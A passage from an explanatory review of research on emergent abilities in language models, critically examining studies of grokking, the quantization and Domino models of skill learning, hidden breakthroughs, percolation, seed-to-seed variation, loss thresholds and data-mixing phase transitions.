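Copying and memory share the second layer, which supplies b and c. The first layer can supply a, which copying requires, or d, which memory requires, and the last term penalises having both. The small constant μ represents the loss that remains even when copying is perfect. If μ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for perfect copying without memory (a, b and c at 1, d at 0) and zero for perfect memory without copying (b, c and d at 1, a at 0).

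Copying still comes first because the researchers put 160 numbers in the list *d* and 20 in the list *a*, and longer lists take longer to learn. Once *d* has grown, the penalty drives *a* back to zero.

If μ were zero, the faster strategy should stay. To test this, the researchers put the exact image the network had to label in the context, which makes matching exact. In-context learning no longer faded. They saw the same in a 12-layer model, but that comparison is less decisive because in-context learning had not faded completely by the end of the ordinary run either.

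### Training without repetition

Memorisation of the kind seen in grokking depends on repetition. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,800 or so sums 40,000 times. Developers usually train a language model on most of its text only about once, so the model has much less opportunity to memorise particular examples and generalise later.

Naidu and colleagues trained their models this way, with at most one pass through the data. The models performed poorly on both training and test examples until the loss fell, so they had no memorising phase. But they had already learned intermediate results by then, such as the carries in binary addition. The researchers call these results "quiet features".

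In another task, the model had to list the points of a network in the order a standard search would visit them. Before the loss dropped sharply, probes could already read the queue of points waiting to be visited. Erasing that queue from a trained model raised its loss from 0.001 to 0.13. In 16-bit addition, by contrast, probes could read the next bit of the first number, but erasing it made no difference. The model therefore does not always use a feature that probes can read. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the drop, so the finished solution may represent them differently.

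Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss barely moves at first because the tasks are all or nothing, so the output can still be wrong when some of the carries are correct. Hidden progress before a jump therefore does not require a competing memorised solution. This hidden progress is also the part of grokking most likely to carry over to language models, since it can happen in a single pass through the training data.

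### The search for grokking in language models

To demonstrate grokking in a large model, researchers would have to show that it fitted some training data, still failed on new data of the same kind, and later improved on the new data. A loss threshold for emergent abilities, such as the one Du et al. propose, does not establish any of this, because a model can reach a given loss without having memorised anything.

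In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the delay in OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter language model whose training text contained little repetition. They took ten checkpoints and gave each some extra training to follow instructions before testing it on mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist subject. They say that grokking "cannot be found" across the data as a whole, but claim to find it in smaller groups of the data.

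They grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them became low and stable, and test questions by when its answers became consistently correct. They then paired each group of texts with a similarly worded group of questions. In the four pairs they plot, accuracy on the questions jumps after the loss on the training texts levels off.

The sorting produces the leap. If the model first becomes consistently correct on a question at the seventh checkpoint, it must have got that question wrong at the sixth. A group of only such questions will go from 0% to 100% between those two checkpoints, even if the model masters the full set at a steady rate. Li and colleagues also concentrated on texts that the model had fitted early, which leaves more time for a later rise.

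The first half of the delay is also doubtful. They count a text as memorised when its loss is low, but acknowledge that in nearly single-pass training the loss can be low before the model has seen the text, in which case the model is already generalising. They have therefore not shown the delay between fitting and generalising that defines grokking.

Their measurements inside the model are more interesting. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many subnetworks but uses only a few for each token. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the model processed those texts through increasingly similar sequences of subnetworks. This similarity tracked test accuracy closely in all four subjects. There were at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both change steadily over training will correlate even if they are unrelated. Still, the result does suggest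 that a language model can keep reorganising itself while its loss on those texts is flat.

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) give stronger evidence of grokking's delay in *Grokking in the Wild*, though not in a large model. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on Wikipedia-style facts and questions that combine two or more of them. The original dataset had about 0.5 such questions per fact. Earlier work suggested that grokking needs at least 3.6, so they used a language model to generate more facts and questions.

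With the added data, there were 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions about whether two places are in the same country. On questions about facts that had never featured in a training question, accuracy reached 96%, compared with 59% for the ordinary model and about 50% for guessing. Abramov and colleagues report that accuracy kept improving after the model had fitted its training data, and this delayed improvement is what defines grokking. Without the added data, the model fitted its training examples perfectly but showed no late improvement.

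The model showed no late jump on questions that chain facts together, such as the nationality of someone's spouse. It scored 93% when the facts had appeared in other training questions and 7% when they hadn't. These figures come from the best of three seeds.

The training conditions were also those of a toy experiment. With 512 examples per step and up to 300,000 steps, the model could have gone through its 9,000 facts and questions roughly 17,000 times. The experiment shows that grokking can occur with facts expressed in words, given a small dataset and enough repetition. To test whether it happens in ordinary pretraining, researchers could take passages that do recur often in a language model's training text and compare the loss on them at each checkpoint with the loss on similar passages the model has never seen.

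## How sudden skills can add up to a smooth loss curve

A large language model's total loss falls so smoothly that developers can forecast it from smaller models. The model has to learn a vast number of skills, and if it acquired each one as abruptly as a toy transformer learns its single task, one might expect the loss to fall in steps.

Averaging hides most of the steps. Suppose sums account for one token in a million, and a model suddenly learns to add, so its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by 0.000005, which is too little to notice.

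### A power law made of jumps

This explains why single jumps are hard to see, but not why the loss follows a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive the power law from three assumptions. A model's knowledge consists of separate skills ("quanta"), each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most useful skills first. And the frequency with which text calls for each skill falls as a power law down the list:

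p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here p_k is the share of tokens that call for skill number k, α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on a single skill. The loss is b on tokens whose skill the model lacks and a on the others. After n skills, the average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α × ζ(α+1))

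The part of the loss that the model can still remove therefore shrinks as n^(−α), which is a power law. If α is 1, text calls for skill k with frequency 6/(π²k²), and the numbers are:

| Skills learned | Uses not yet covered | Uses covered by the next skill | Next skill's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.50% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006% | 0.1% |

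Each skill appears in one jump, but after the first hundred skills, each jump removes only about 1% of the remaining loss. On a scaling-law graph, the loss would look like a smooth line.

Michaud and colleagues connect skills with model size by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A model with N parameters then learns a number of skills proportional to N, and its removable loss falls as N^(−α). For training time, they assume that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. The removable loss after S steps is then proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)). In the example, ten times as many parameters give ten times as many skills, but ten times as many steps give only about 3.2 times as many.

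### A dataset built to fit the theory

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity tasks at once. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects the three task bits whose parity the network must output. Task frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common task appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

The experiment used a simple network with one hidden layer, not a transformer. Its loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the average over all tasks fell smoothly. Larger networks and networks trained on more data learned more tasks, roughly from most to least frequent.

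The exponents matched the theory less well. Learning time grew as p^(−0.81), not as 1/p, so the network learned rare tasks sooner than predicted. The loss fell with training steps with an exponent of about 0.45, while the theory predicts 0.29. Michaud and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which is fair. They built separate skills and a power law into the data, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary text has either.

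### The search for separate skills in Pythia

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the loss on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia models of seven sizes. The average loss of the first six sizes fell as a power law with exponent 0.083, but the seventh did not fit the trend. If the theory holds, that exponent is α, and there is a very long tail of rarely needed skills, so a model would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its removable loss.

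On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues describe these patterns with terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many. With enough skills per token, the theory can fit almost any smooth curve, which makes it hard to refute. The sharp drops are uncertain too, because Michaud and colleagues did only one training run per size and say that noise between runs could have produced them.

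They also tried to identify the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts with over 90% probability, leaving out those it could copy from earlier in the text. For each token, they computed the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's parameters. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, since the model probably uses the same parts of itself to predict them. Many of the groups made sense. One consisted of tokens that continued a numerical sequence.

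The theory predicts that the sizes of these groups, ranked from largest to smallest, should fall with a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was about −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues count as agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But when they tried the method on the parity tasks, where they knew the slope should be −1.4, it gave about −1.1. With an error of 0.3, a wide range of slopes would have counted as agreement. The groups also come from a single finished model, so they can't show whether it learned any of these skills suddenly.

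Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They concede that a smooth process might explain the loss more simply than many hidden jumps.

### Skills that compete for the same updates

A network can learn a rare parity task faster than the theory predicts, possibly because of the training algorithm. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network began improving rapidly on the rarer task just as it finished learning the common one, which Liu, Liu and colleagues call the Domino effect.

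Their Geometry model reproduces the effect. It represents each skill as a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and the skill's level is how far training has moved the network in that direction. With plain gradient descent, in which each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, two skills whose directions are at right angles don't interfere, and the time to learn each one is roughly proportional to 1/p.

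Developers usually train language models with more elaborate algorithms, such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's movement. In an extreme form called SignGD, every parameter moves by the same amount, and the sign of its gradient sets the direction. The common skill has the larger gradient, so it sets the direction for nearly every parameter. Once the network has learned that skill, the skill's gradient vanishes and the rarer skill's gradient sets the direction instead. In simulations, Adam's behavior fell between that of plain gradient descent and SignGD.

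Liu and colleagues condense this competition into a formula:

speed of learning skill i ∝ p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0)

Here u_i is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, and N_0 is wasted movement. If two skills have frequencies of 90% and 10% and there is no waste, the rare skill gets 10% of the movement at first. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common skill, it has learned 40% of the rare one, which now gets 87% of the movement. The more unequal the frequencies, the closer the network comes to learning the skills one at a time. In the limit, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino model, every skill takes equally long to learn once the network starts on it.

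The Domino model and the quantization model agree about model size but disagree about training time:

| | Quantization model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach skill k | Proportional to 1/p_k | Proportional to k |
| Skill 100 compared with skill 1, if α = 1 | 10,000 times as long | 100 times as long |
| Removable loss with N parameters | N^(−α) | N^(−α) |
| Removable loss after S steps | S^(−α/(α+1)) | S^(−α) |

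Measurements of language models don't yet settle whether the quantization model or the Domino model is right. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the original fit gave an exponent of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for training steps or data. Given the 0.34, the quantization model predicts a training exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34, so the original fit is closer to the quantization model. A later fit to the same data gave a training exponent of 0.37, which is closer to the Domino model. In Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 for training steps, below both predictions. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 parity tasks, the best-performing versions of Adam tended to give exponents between the two predictions.

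A more informative test would remove a common skill from the training data while keeping the number of examples of a rarer one unchanged. If skills compete, as in the Domino model, the network should learn the rarer skill sooner. If it learns them independently, the timing should stay the same. Another test would be to train with plain gradient descent, which should weaken the tendency to learn skills one after another.

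The Geometry model can also have more skills than parameters, in which case the directions overlap and learning one skill can damage another. With 1,000 skills whose frequencies fell as 1/k, the loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.34, the same as for Chinchilla. The other two models predict an exponent of zero for these frequencies. The match with Chinchilla depends on a guess about how common each skill is, which the gradient groups in Pythia are too imprecise to confirm.

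Skills in these models can improve gradually rather than suddenly. In the Domino model, each skill improves at a constant speed throughout its turn. In the Geometry model, skills of similar frequency improve together and fairly smoothly. The total loss declines smoothly in both cases.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth curve

If a smooth loss curve does contain sudden changes, we should be able to find them by splitting up the loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for this called POLCA. It splits the loss by token, as Michaud and colleagues did, and then by direction in parameter space, because predicting one token may depend on several skills.

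Between two checkpoints, training moves the model some distance along each direction. The change in a token's loss that belongs to direction b is approximately

(slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance moved along b)

plus a small correction for curvature. If the slope is −0.3 and the model moves 0.2 units, that direction accounts for a fall of 0.06. Adding up these changes over training gives each token one curve per direction. The researchers choose directions in which the loss curves most steeply at successive checkpoints, drop those along which the average loss does not fall, and group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

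The first test used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning three-digit addition. Grouping the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves produced groups that corresponded to positions, such as the tens or the hundreds, but none that corresponded to carrying a one. The best group contained 51% carries. With POLCA, the best group contained 97% carries and included about three-quarters of the relevant carries.

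Part of this improvement may come from having more chances, because POLCA produces a new set of groups for each of up to 50 directions and the comparison uses the best group from any of them. Randomly chosen directions produced a group with 90% carries. Splitting the loss by direction seems to help, but the choice of direction matters less for finding carries than the headline figures suggest.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted hidden breakthroughs, meaning those after step 1,000, when the average loss has flattened out. They found them in 35.5% of the POLCA groups, 3% of the groups from random directions and none of the groups from the ordinary loss. They date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the count shows that many groups changed late, but not that they changed suddenly. The evidence for suddenness comes from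 the plotted curves, some of which drop steeply while the ordinary loss of the same tokens hardly changes.

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They could describe at least one group with a simple grammatical label in 22 of the 26 directions they kept. In one group, for example, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Several groups showed sudden changes at different times, although their ordinary loss was smooth.

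It is less clear whether these changes are new abilities. When the loss falls suddenly along one direction but not overall, either the fall is small or movement in other directions offsets it, so the model's predictions may have improved only gradually. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test whether undoing the movement along a direction removes the skill, and they partly chose the labels by hand. Their conclusion that a model either knows a concept or doesn't, with little in between, goes beyond this evidence. The method would also be hard to apply to a large model, because it needs very frequent checkpoints and a compute-heavy calculation of curvature.

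### Skills that build on other skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but some are easier to learn after others. Liu and colleagues show this with three parity tasks. One uses bits 1 and 2, another uses bits 3 and 4, and the third uses all four, so a network can solve it by combining the answers to the other two. The network began to learn the four-bit task just after it mastered the two-bit ones. When the researchers changed the four-bit task to use unrelated bits, the network learned it much later.

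Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied this kind of dependence in a transformer learning an artificial language. The language has a grammar and rules about which words go together, much as a man can walk in English but a telephone can't. It has 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. The transformer trains mostly on producing valid sentences. It also trains on two narrower tasks, which are putting scrambled sentences back in order and writing a sentence that contains given words. The researchers generate new sentences at every step.

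The model learned in three phases:

| Phase | Starts around | What the model learns | Effect on the narrower tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The first 100 steps | To write grammatical sentences | More words in the right place, but few correct sentences |
| Verbs | Step 1,000 | Which subjects and objects go with which verbs | Sudden improvement shortly afterwards |
| Descriptions | Step 10,000 | Which descriptions fit which nouns | Steady improvement on sentences with descriptions |

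The losses on the individual tasks also dropped when the model learned about verbs, so thresholded scoring cannot be the whole explanation. The drop looked smoother in the total loss. A further experiment supports the idea that the narrower tasks depend on the general rules, which the order of events alone doesn't prove. When the researchers added more descriptive properties, the model learned grammar and verbs at the same points in training as before, and only the skills that involve descriptions came later.

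To explain the third phase, Lubana and colleagues use percolation theory, the study of when scattered links join into a large network. They treat the nouns and properties as two columns, with a line between any two that the model has seen together. This is called a bipartite graph because lines run only between the columns. For example, the model might have seen "man" with "walk" and "stoic", "lawyer" with "walk", and "telephone" with "ring". It has never seen a stoic lawyer, but it can infer that lawyers may be stoic because a path runs from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic". It can't make the same inference about "lawyer" and "ring", because no path connects them.

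With few lines, the graph consists of small islands, and the model can infer little. If lines appear at random, a large connected cluster starts to form once their number reaches about

√(number of nouns × number of properties)

For 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, this is about 4,000 lines out of 16.2 million possible pairs. With more lines than that, paths connect many nouns and properties that have never occurred together.

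The model does seem to make such inferences. It scored 30% to 35% on a test of whether descriptions fit their nouns, while memorising the pairs in its training data would have got it to about 15%, or 20% at best. But the improvement began with a bend in the curve rather than a vertical jump, and the score then grew in proportion to the logarithm of training time. This agrees with the theory, in which the largest cluster grows continuously from the threshold.

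The theory also predicts that with twice as many properties, the improvement should start √2 times as late, a delay of about 41%. When Lubana and colleagues replotted the curves with training time divided by the square root of the number of properties, the bends lined up well on the test of descriptions. But the theory doesn't predict the actual step at which the bend will come. If the model learned just one new pair per step, it would have 4,000 lines by step 4,000, yet the improvement began at around step 10,000. The model may need to see a pair several times before it can use it.

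Unscrambling did not fit the theory. For sentences with descriptions, the time at which improvement began scaled with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so doubling the properties made improvement start about 2.8 times as late. With 1,800 nouns, the power rose to nearly 2, though it stayed at 0.5 for the test of descriptions. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation yet. The theory therefore predicts when a model gains general knowledge better than when it improves at a task that uses that knowledge, and most benchmarks for language models measure tasks.

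### From skills to benchmarks

A large model's average loss would be smooth whether its skills arrived suddenly or gradually, so a smooth curve is not evidence against sudden skills. We can distinguish the two only by measuring performance on particular tokens or tasks. Baherwani and colleagues saw abilities appear between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, which suggests that at least some skills arrive suddenly in language models.

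It is harder to argue from a sudden skill in a toy model to a sudden jump on a benchmark. According to Michaud and colleagues, a benchmark score should rise sharply if it depends on one skill or on several that models learn at about the same scale, and gradually if models learn the skills at widely different scales. A jump in three-digit addition therefore doesn't show that addition is a single skill, especially under exact-match scoring. Even in the small transformer that Kangaslahti and colleagues studied, the digit positions had different loss curves, and carrying was an additional skill.

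Wei and colleagues listed unscrambling words as an emergent ability. In Lubana and colleagues' toy version, it improved in two stages. The model first learned to unscramble sentences that need only grammar and verbs, and much later began to improve on those that need descriptions. Its score would jump early and then level off on a benchmark containing mostly the first kind, but on one containing mostly the second, the same model would seem to have no ability until thousands of steps later.

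## How jumps arise between models of different size

A skill that models acquire suddenly during training can also produce a jump between model sizes, because training may end before some models have learned it. A model that would have learned the skill a little later then seems unable to do the task. If larger models tend to learn the skill sooner, most large models will have it when their training ends and most small ones won't.

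### An illustration with waiting times

Suppose that a model has the same small chance of acquiring a skill at every training step, and never loses it afterwards. If the average wait is τ steps, the chance that the model has the skill after T steps is

P = 1 − exp(−T/τ)

The waiting times in this table are invented, but 143,000 steps is the length of a Pythia run:

| Model | Average wait in steps | Chance of having the skill after 143,000 steps | Chance after 286,000 steps |
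|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 400,000 | 30% | 51% |
| Medium | 143,000 | 63% | 86% |
| Large | 50,000 | 94% | 99.7% |

The chance that a model has the skill rises steadily with size, but a researcher who trains one model of each size gets only three yes-or-no results. With runs of 143,000 steps, there is a 66% probability that the graph will show a single clean jump, with the skill absent below some size and present from that size up. The jump comes between the small and medium models in 42% of cases and between the medium and large ones in 24%. In another 10%, the small and large models have the skill but the medium one lacks it.

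Real waiting times probably vary less than the formula implies. In toy transformers, a circuit builds up during the plateau, so a run that has waited a long time is closer to the drop than one that has just started, whereas the formula gives both the same chance of dropping soon. If the waits at each size were all close to the average, nearly every run of one size could succeed while nearly every run of a slightly smaller size failed, and the jump would remain no matter how many runs the researcher did.

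In either case, longer training should move the jump towards smaller models, as the last column shows. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied are broadly consistent with this, since larger ones learned to copy earlier on average and some small ones never learned to.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on chance by training small transformers of each size many times, changing only the random seed. They trained 250 models of each size to count from one number to another, so "5, 9" should produce 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. They trained another 200 of each size to add two numbers, writing the answer backwards and using markers to line up the digits. The researchers varied the number of layers and the width of each layer separately.

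The test problems were longer than the training problems. Models trained on counting sequences of up to 30 numbers had to produce sequences of 60, and models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers. A model therefore needed a rule that still works beyond the lengths in its training data.

At many sizes, the addition models' accuracy on the longer sums was bimodal, with one cluster of models that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose more gradually. A small change in that share can cause the jump. If 45% of runs succeed at one size and 55% at the next, the most common result changes from failure to success.

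From the 250 counting seeds, Zhao and colleagues picked one whose scores jumped from one size to the next and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. They chose these two because they were extreme, so the comparison doesn't show how often either pattern occurs. They also acknowledge that sharing a seed doesn't link models of different sizes, because the same random number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different shapes. Each curve is in effect a set of independent draws, one per size, like the three results in the illustration.

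Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, so the researchers also used a continuous metric. For each test sum, they took the loss on the digit the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all the sums. Exact match also depends on the worst digit, since one wrong digit fails the whole answer, but it imposes a cutoff that the continuous metric avoids. The addition models still fell into two clusters. For counting, the failures were more spread out and looked less like a separate group.

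This partly answers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument about scoring, because the individual models really differ, and the proportion of each kind changes gradually.

### The smallest model that can do it

Part of the pattern on the addition task was abrupt. No model below a certain size could handle the longer sums, but some models at that size did so very well. The threshold was three layers when the researchers varied depth and two attention heads per layer when they varied width. There was no intermediate size at which all the runs were slightly successful. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires.

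However, the steps between model sizes were coarse. The smallest possible change in depth is one layer, and going from one head to two doubles the width. An abrupt change across such a step is less surprising than one between two nearly identical models. On the counting task, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but always failed on longer sequences, regardless of width. Similarly, standard one-layer transformers can't form induction heads.

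The minimum capacity for addition was smaller than the size at which the typical model succeeded. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would therefore probably have overestimated how large a model must be to learn addition. Likewise, one failed run doesn't rule out that another model of the same size could learn a dangerous skill.

Larger models are not always more likely to learn a task. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer counting models, average accuracy fell before it rose again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

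These failures differ from the ones in the waiting-time illustration. The researchers trained every model until it had mastered the lengths in its training data, so a failed run had probably settled on a rule that works only for those lengths. Further training might not help such a run, whereas it would be enough for a run in which the circuit had not yet formed. Both kinds of failure can make the share of successful runs grow with model size, and distinguishing them requires experiments with longer training.

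### Two clusters on a multiple-choice exam

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by taking two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and replacing the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, on subjects from history to law. They report 80 such restarts for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures with the larger model.

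With 5% practice questions in the mixture, most of the 500-million-parameter models scored near 0%. With 10%, they split into a cluster near 0% and a cluster at 25% or above. When the share exceeded 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level in every run with 10% practice questions.

A score of 0% is much worse than guessing, which would give 25%. The models in the lower cluster were mostly failing to give a valid answer, rather than choosing wrong options. Most of the jump therefore comes from learning the answer format, as Zhao and colleagues say, and only scores above 25% reflect knowledge of the subjects.

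The split remained when they measured loss. A statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution at the 10% mixture (p < 0.001). The loss on the training mixture formed one smooth peak over the same 80 seeds, so the low-scoring runs were not generally bad language models. But loss doesn't separate format from knowledge, because a model that gives little probability to any of the four letters has a high loss even if it ranks the correct letter highest. Rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 1 would be a better test of knowledge.

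The larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not be the only reason the larger model's results were more reliable. All the restarts of a given size also began with the same pretrained lower layers, so they show that relearning a format can depend on luck, but not that 80 separately pretrained models would differ as much.

### Two rules for forming a question

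In the other language experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule in English is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Moving the first auxiliary instead would produce "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules. The training data also contained statements that the model had to copy, and some of these had a nested structure that encourages the correct rule.

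The researchers trained 80 models for each condition and tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. When the nested sentences reached 10% of the copied statements, the average score rose from near 0% to about 80%. Individual models scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%, so most had adopted the correct rule and some the wrong one.

This result doesn't fit Zhao and colleagues' general account very well. They argue that jumps in single runs hide gradual changes in the odds, but here the average over 80 runs also jumped. A gradual change might appear in mixtures with slightly fewer nested sentences, or the odds might depend sharply on the data.

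Deeper models applied one rule more consistently, but it was not always the correct one. With 90% nested sentences, three-layer models scored around 70%, apparently applying neither rule reliably. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. A developer who trained one model of each depth would probably see the score rise, but could also see it fall from about 70% to 0%.

### A threshold in the loss

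The experiments so far treat training time and model size as separate influences. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replace both with the model's loss on its pretraining text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on twelve sets of questions after roughly every 43 billion tokens of training.

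When the researchers plotted scores against loss, the points from all three models lay on nearly the same curve. A small model that had trained for a long time performed about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, followed the same curves.

On eight of the question sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). All 28 smaller models finished training with a loss too high to score noticeably above chance on these four.

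If an ability depends only on the loss, then a scale-wise jump and a change during training can be the same event plotted on different axes. Du and colleagues derive the size threshold from a scaling law. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N parameters is

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that no model can get below, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below η, the model needs at least

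N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Models below this size stay at chance however smoothly their loss improves with scale. The threshold is also very sensitive to η when η is close to L∞. With the exponent of 0.34 measured for Chinchilla, halving the gap between η and L∞ makes the required model almost eight times as large.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score had been improving before that, which looks like hidden progress. With four options, however, this score adds up the squared errors on all of them, so a model that always assigns 25% to each gets

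(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A lower Brier score is better, and the models' scores fell below 0.75 only at the threshold. Before that, the scores may have improved just because the models became less confident in wrong answers.

Learning the answer format doesn't easily explain the common threshold, because RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, and GSM8K requires a written solution. Du and colleagues suspect that the four late tasks are harder. Alternatively, the flat average may hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty and found that as models grew, scores first rose on easy questions and fell on hard ones, then both trends reversed. Overall performance stayed flat while these trends cancelled out, and rose sharply once scores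 on the easy questions started rising again.

Performance begins to improve only after the loss passes what Du and colleagues call a "tipping point", and it then climbs gradually. This delayed, gradual improvement differs from the sudden drop in loss in a toy transformer. Either pattern could produce a steep rise in performance between two widely spaced model sizes.

An exam like MMLU covers many subjects, so the gradual climb in scores could still come from many skills learned suddenly at different times. Du and colleagues did not break the scores down in a way that would show whether this happened.

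The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. The loss also does not always determine what a model can do. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady et al. on two models that had equally good losses on text but very different abilities once the data changed.

### When a small share of the data isn't worth learning

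A jump between model sizes can also happen without luck or a late-forming circuit. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's date and city of birth, university, subject and employer, worded differently each time. A model got credit for a fact only if it completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

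The researchers trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of data that included 320,000 biographies. When the share of biographies in the data was held constant, small models memorised almost none of them, but accuracy rose rapidly to above 60% once models passed a certain size. That size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the data.

Changing the share had a similar effect when the model stayed the same size. For the 70-million-parameter model, the averages over three seeds were:

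| Biographies as a share of training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4%. The standard deviation between seeds never exceeded 3.1 percentage points, so these runs did not split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The transitions also appeared in the validation loss, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

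Gu and colleagues explain the jump by the model's limited capacity. A model that minimises its total loss should use each unit of capacity where it lowers that loss the most. Web text is so varied that there is always more to learn from it, but each further unit of capacity spent on it lowers the loss by less. Each memorised biography, however, lowers the loss by about as much as the one before.

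A simplified version of the argument gives the threshold. Let r be the share of biographies, and suppose that one unit of capacity lowers the loss on biographies by k. If M units of capacity bring the loss on web text down to a constant plus A × M^(−α), the next unit is worth

r × k if the model spends it on biographies

(1 − r) × αA × M^(−(α+1)) if the model spends it on web text

The model should therefore start memorising biographies when

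r / (1 − r) > (αA/k) × M^(−(α+1))

A larger model has already learned the most useful things from the web, so learning biographies becomes worthwhile when they make up a smaller share of the training data. For example, if α = 0.34 and a model's threshold is 30%, the threshold for a model with twice the capacity would be about 14%.

In this simplified version, the amount memorised grows from zero at the threshold with every extra unit of capacity, rather than jumping, until the model has memorised all the biographies. The scores in the table follow a similar pattern, with a flat stretch and then a steep climb. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, the scores rose more sharply, from near zero at a 30% share to about 80% at a 40% share, but the researchers tested no shares in between.

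The argument also implies that removing biographies could help the model recall more facts, because it would see each remaining biography more often. Gu and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with fewer biographies, keeping their share of the training data at 20%. The model recalled 1.2% of the facts about the original 1.28 million people when 800,000 biographies were left, and 39.8% when 720,000 were left.

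Longer training did much less. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on 512 billion tokens and seeing each biography about 3,000 times. In the waiting-time illustration, a model trained 16 times as long would almost certainly have learned the skill. The two explanations overlap somewhat, though, because the time needed to memorise a given number of facts rose at least exponentially as the share shrank, and a very long wait can look the same as a lack of capacity.

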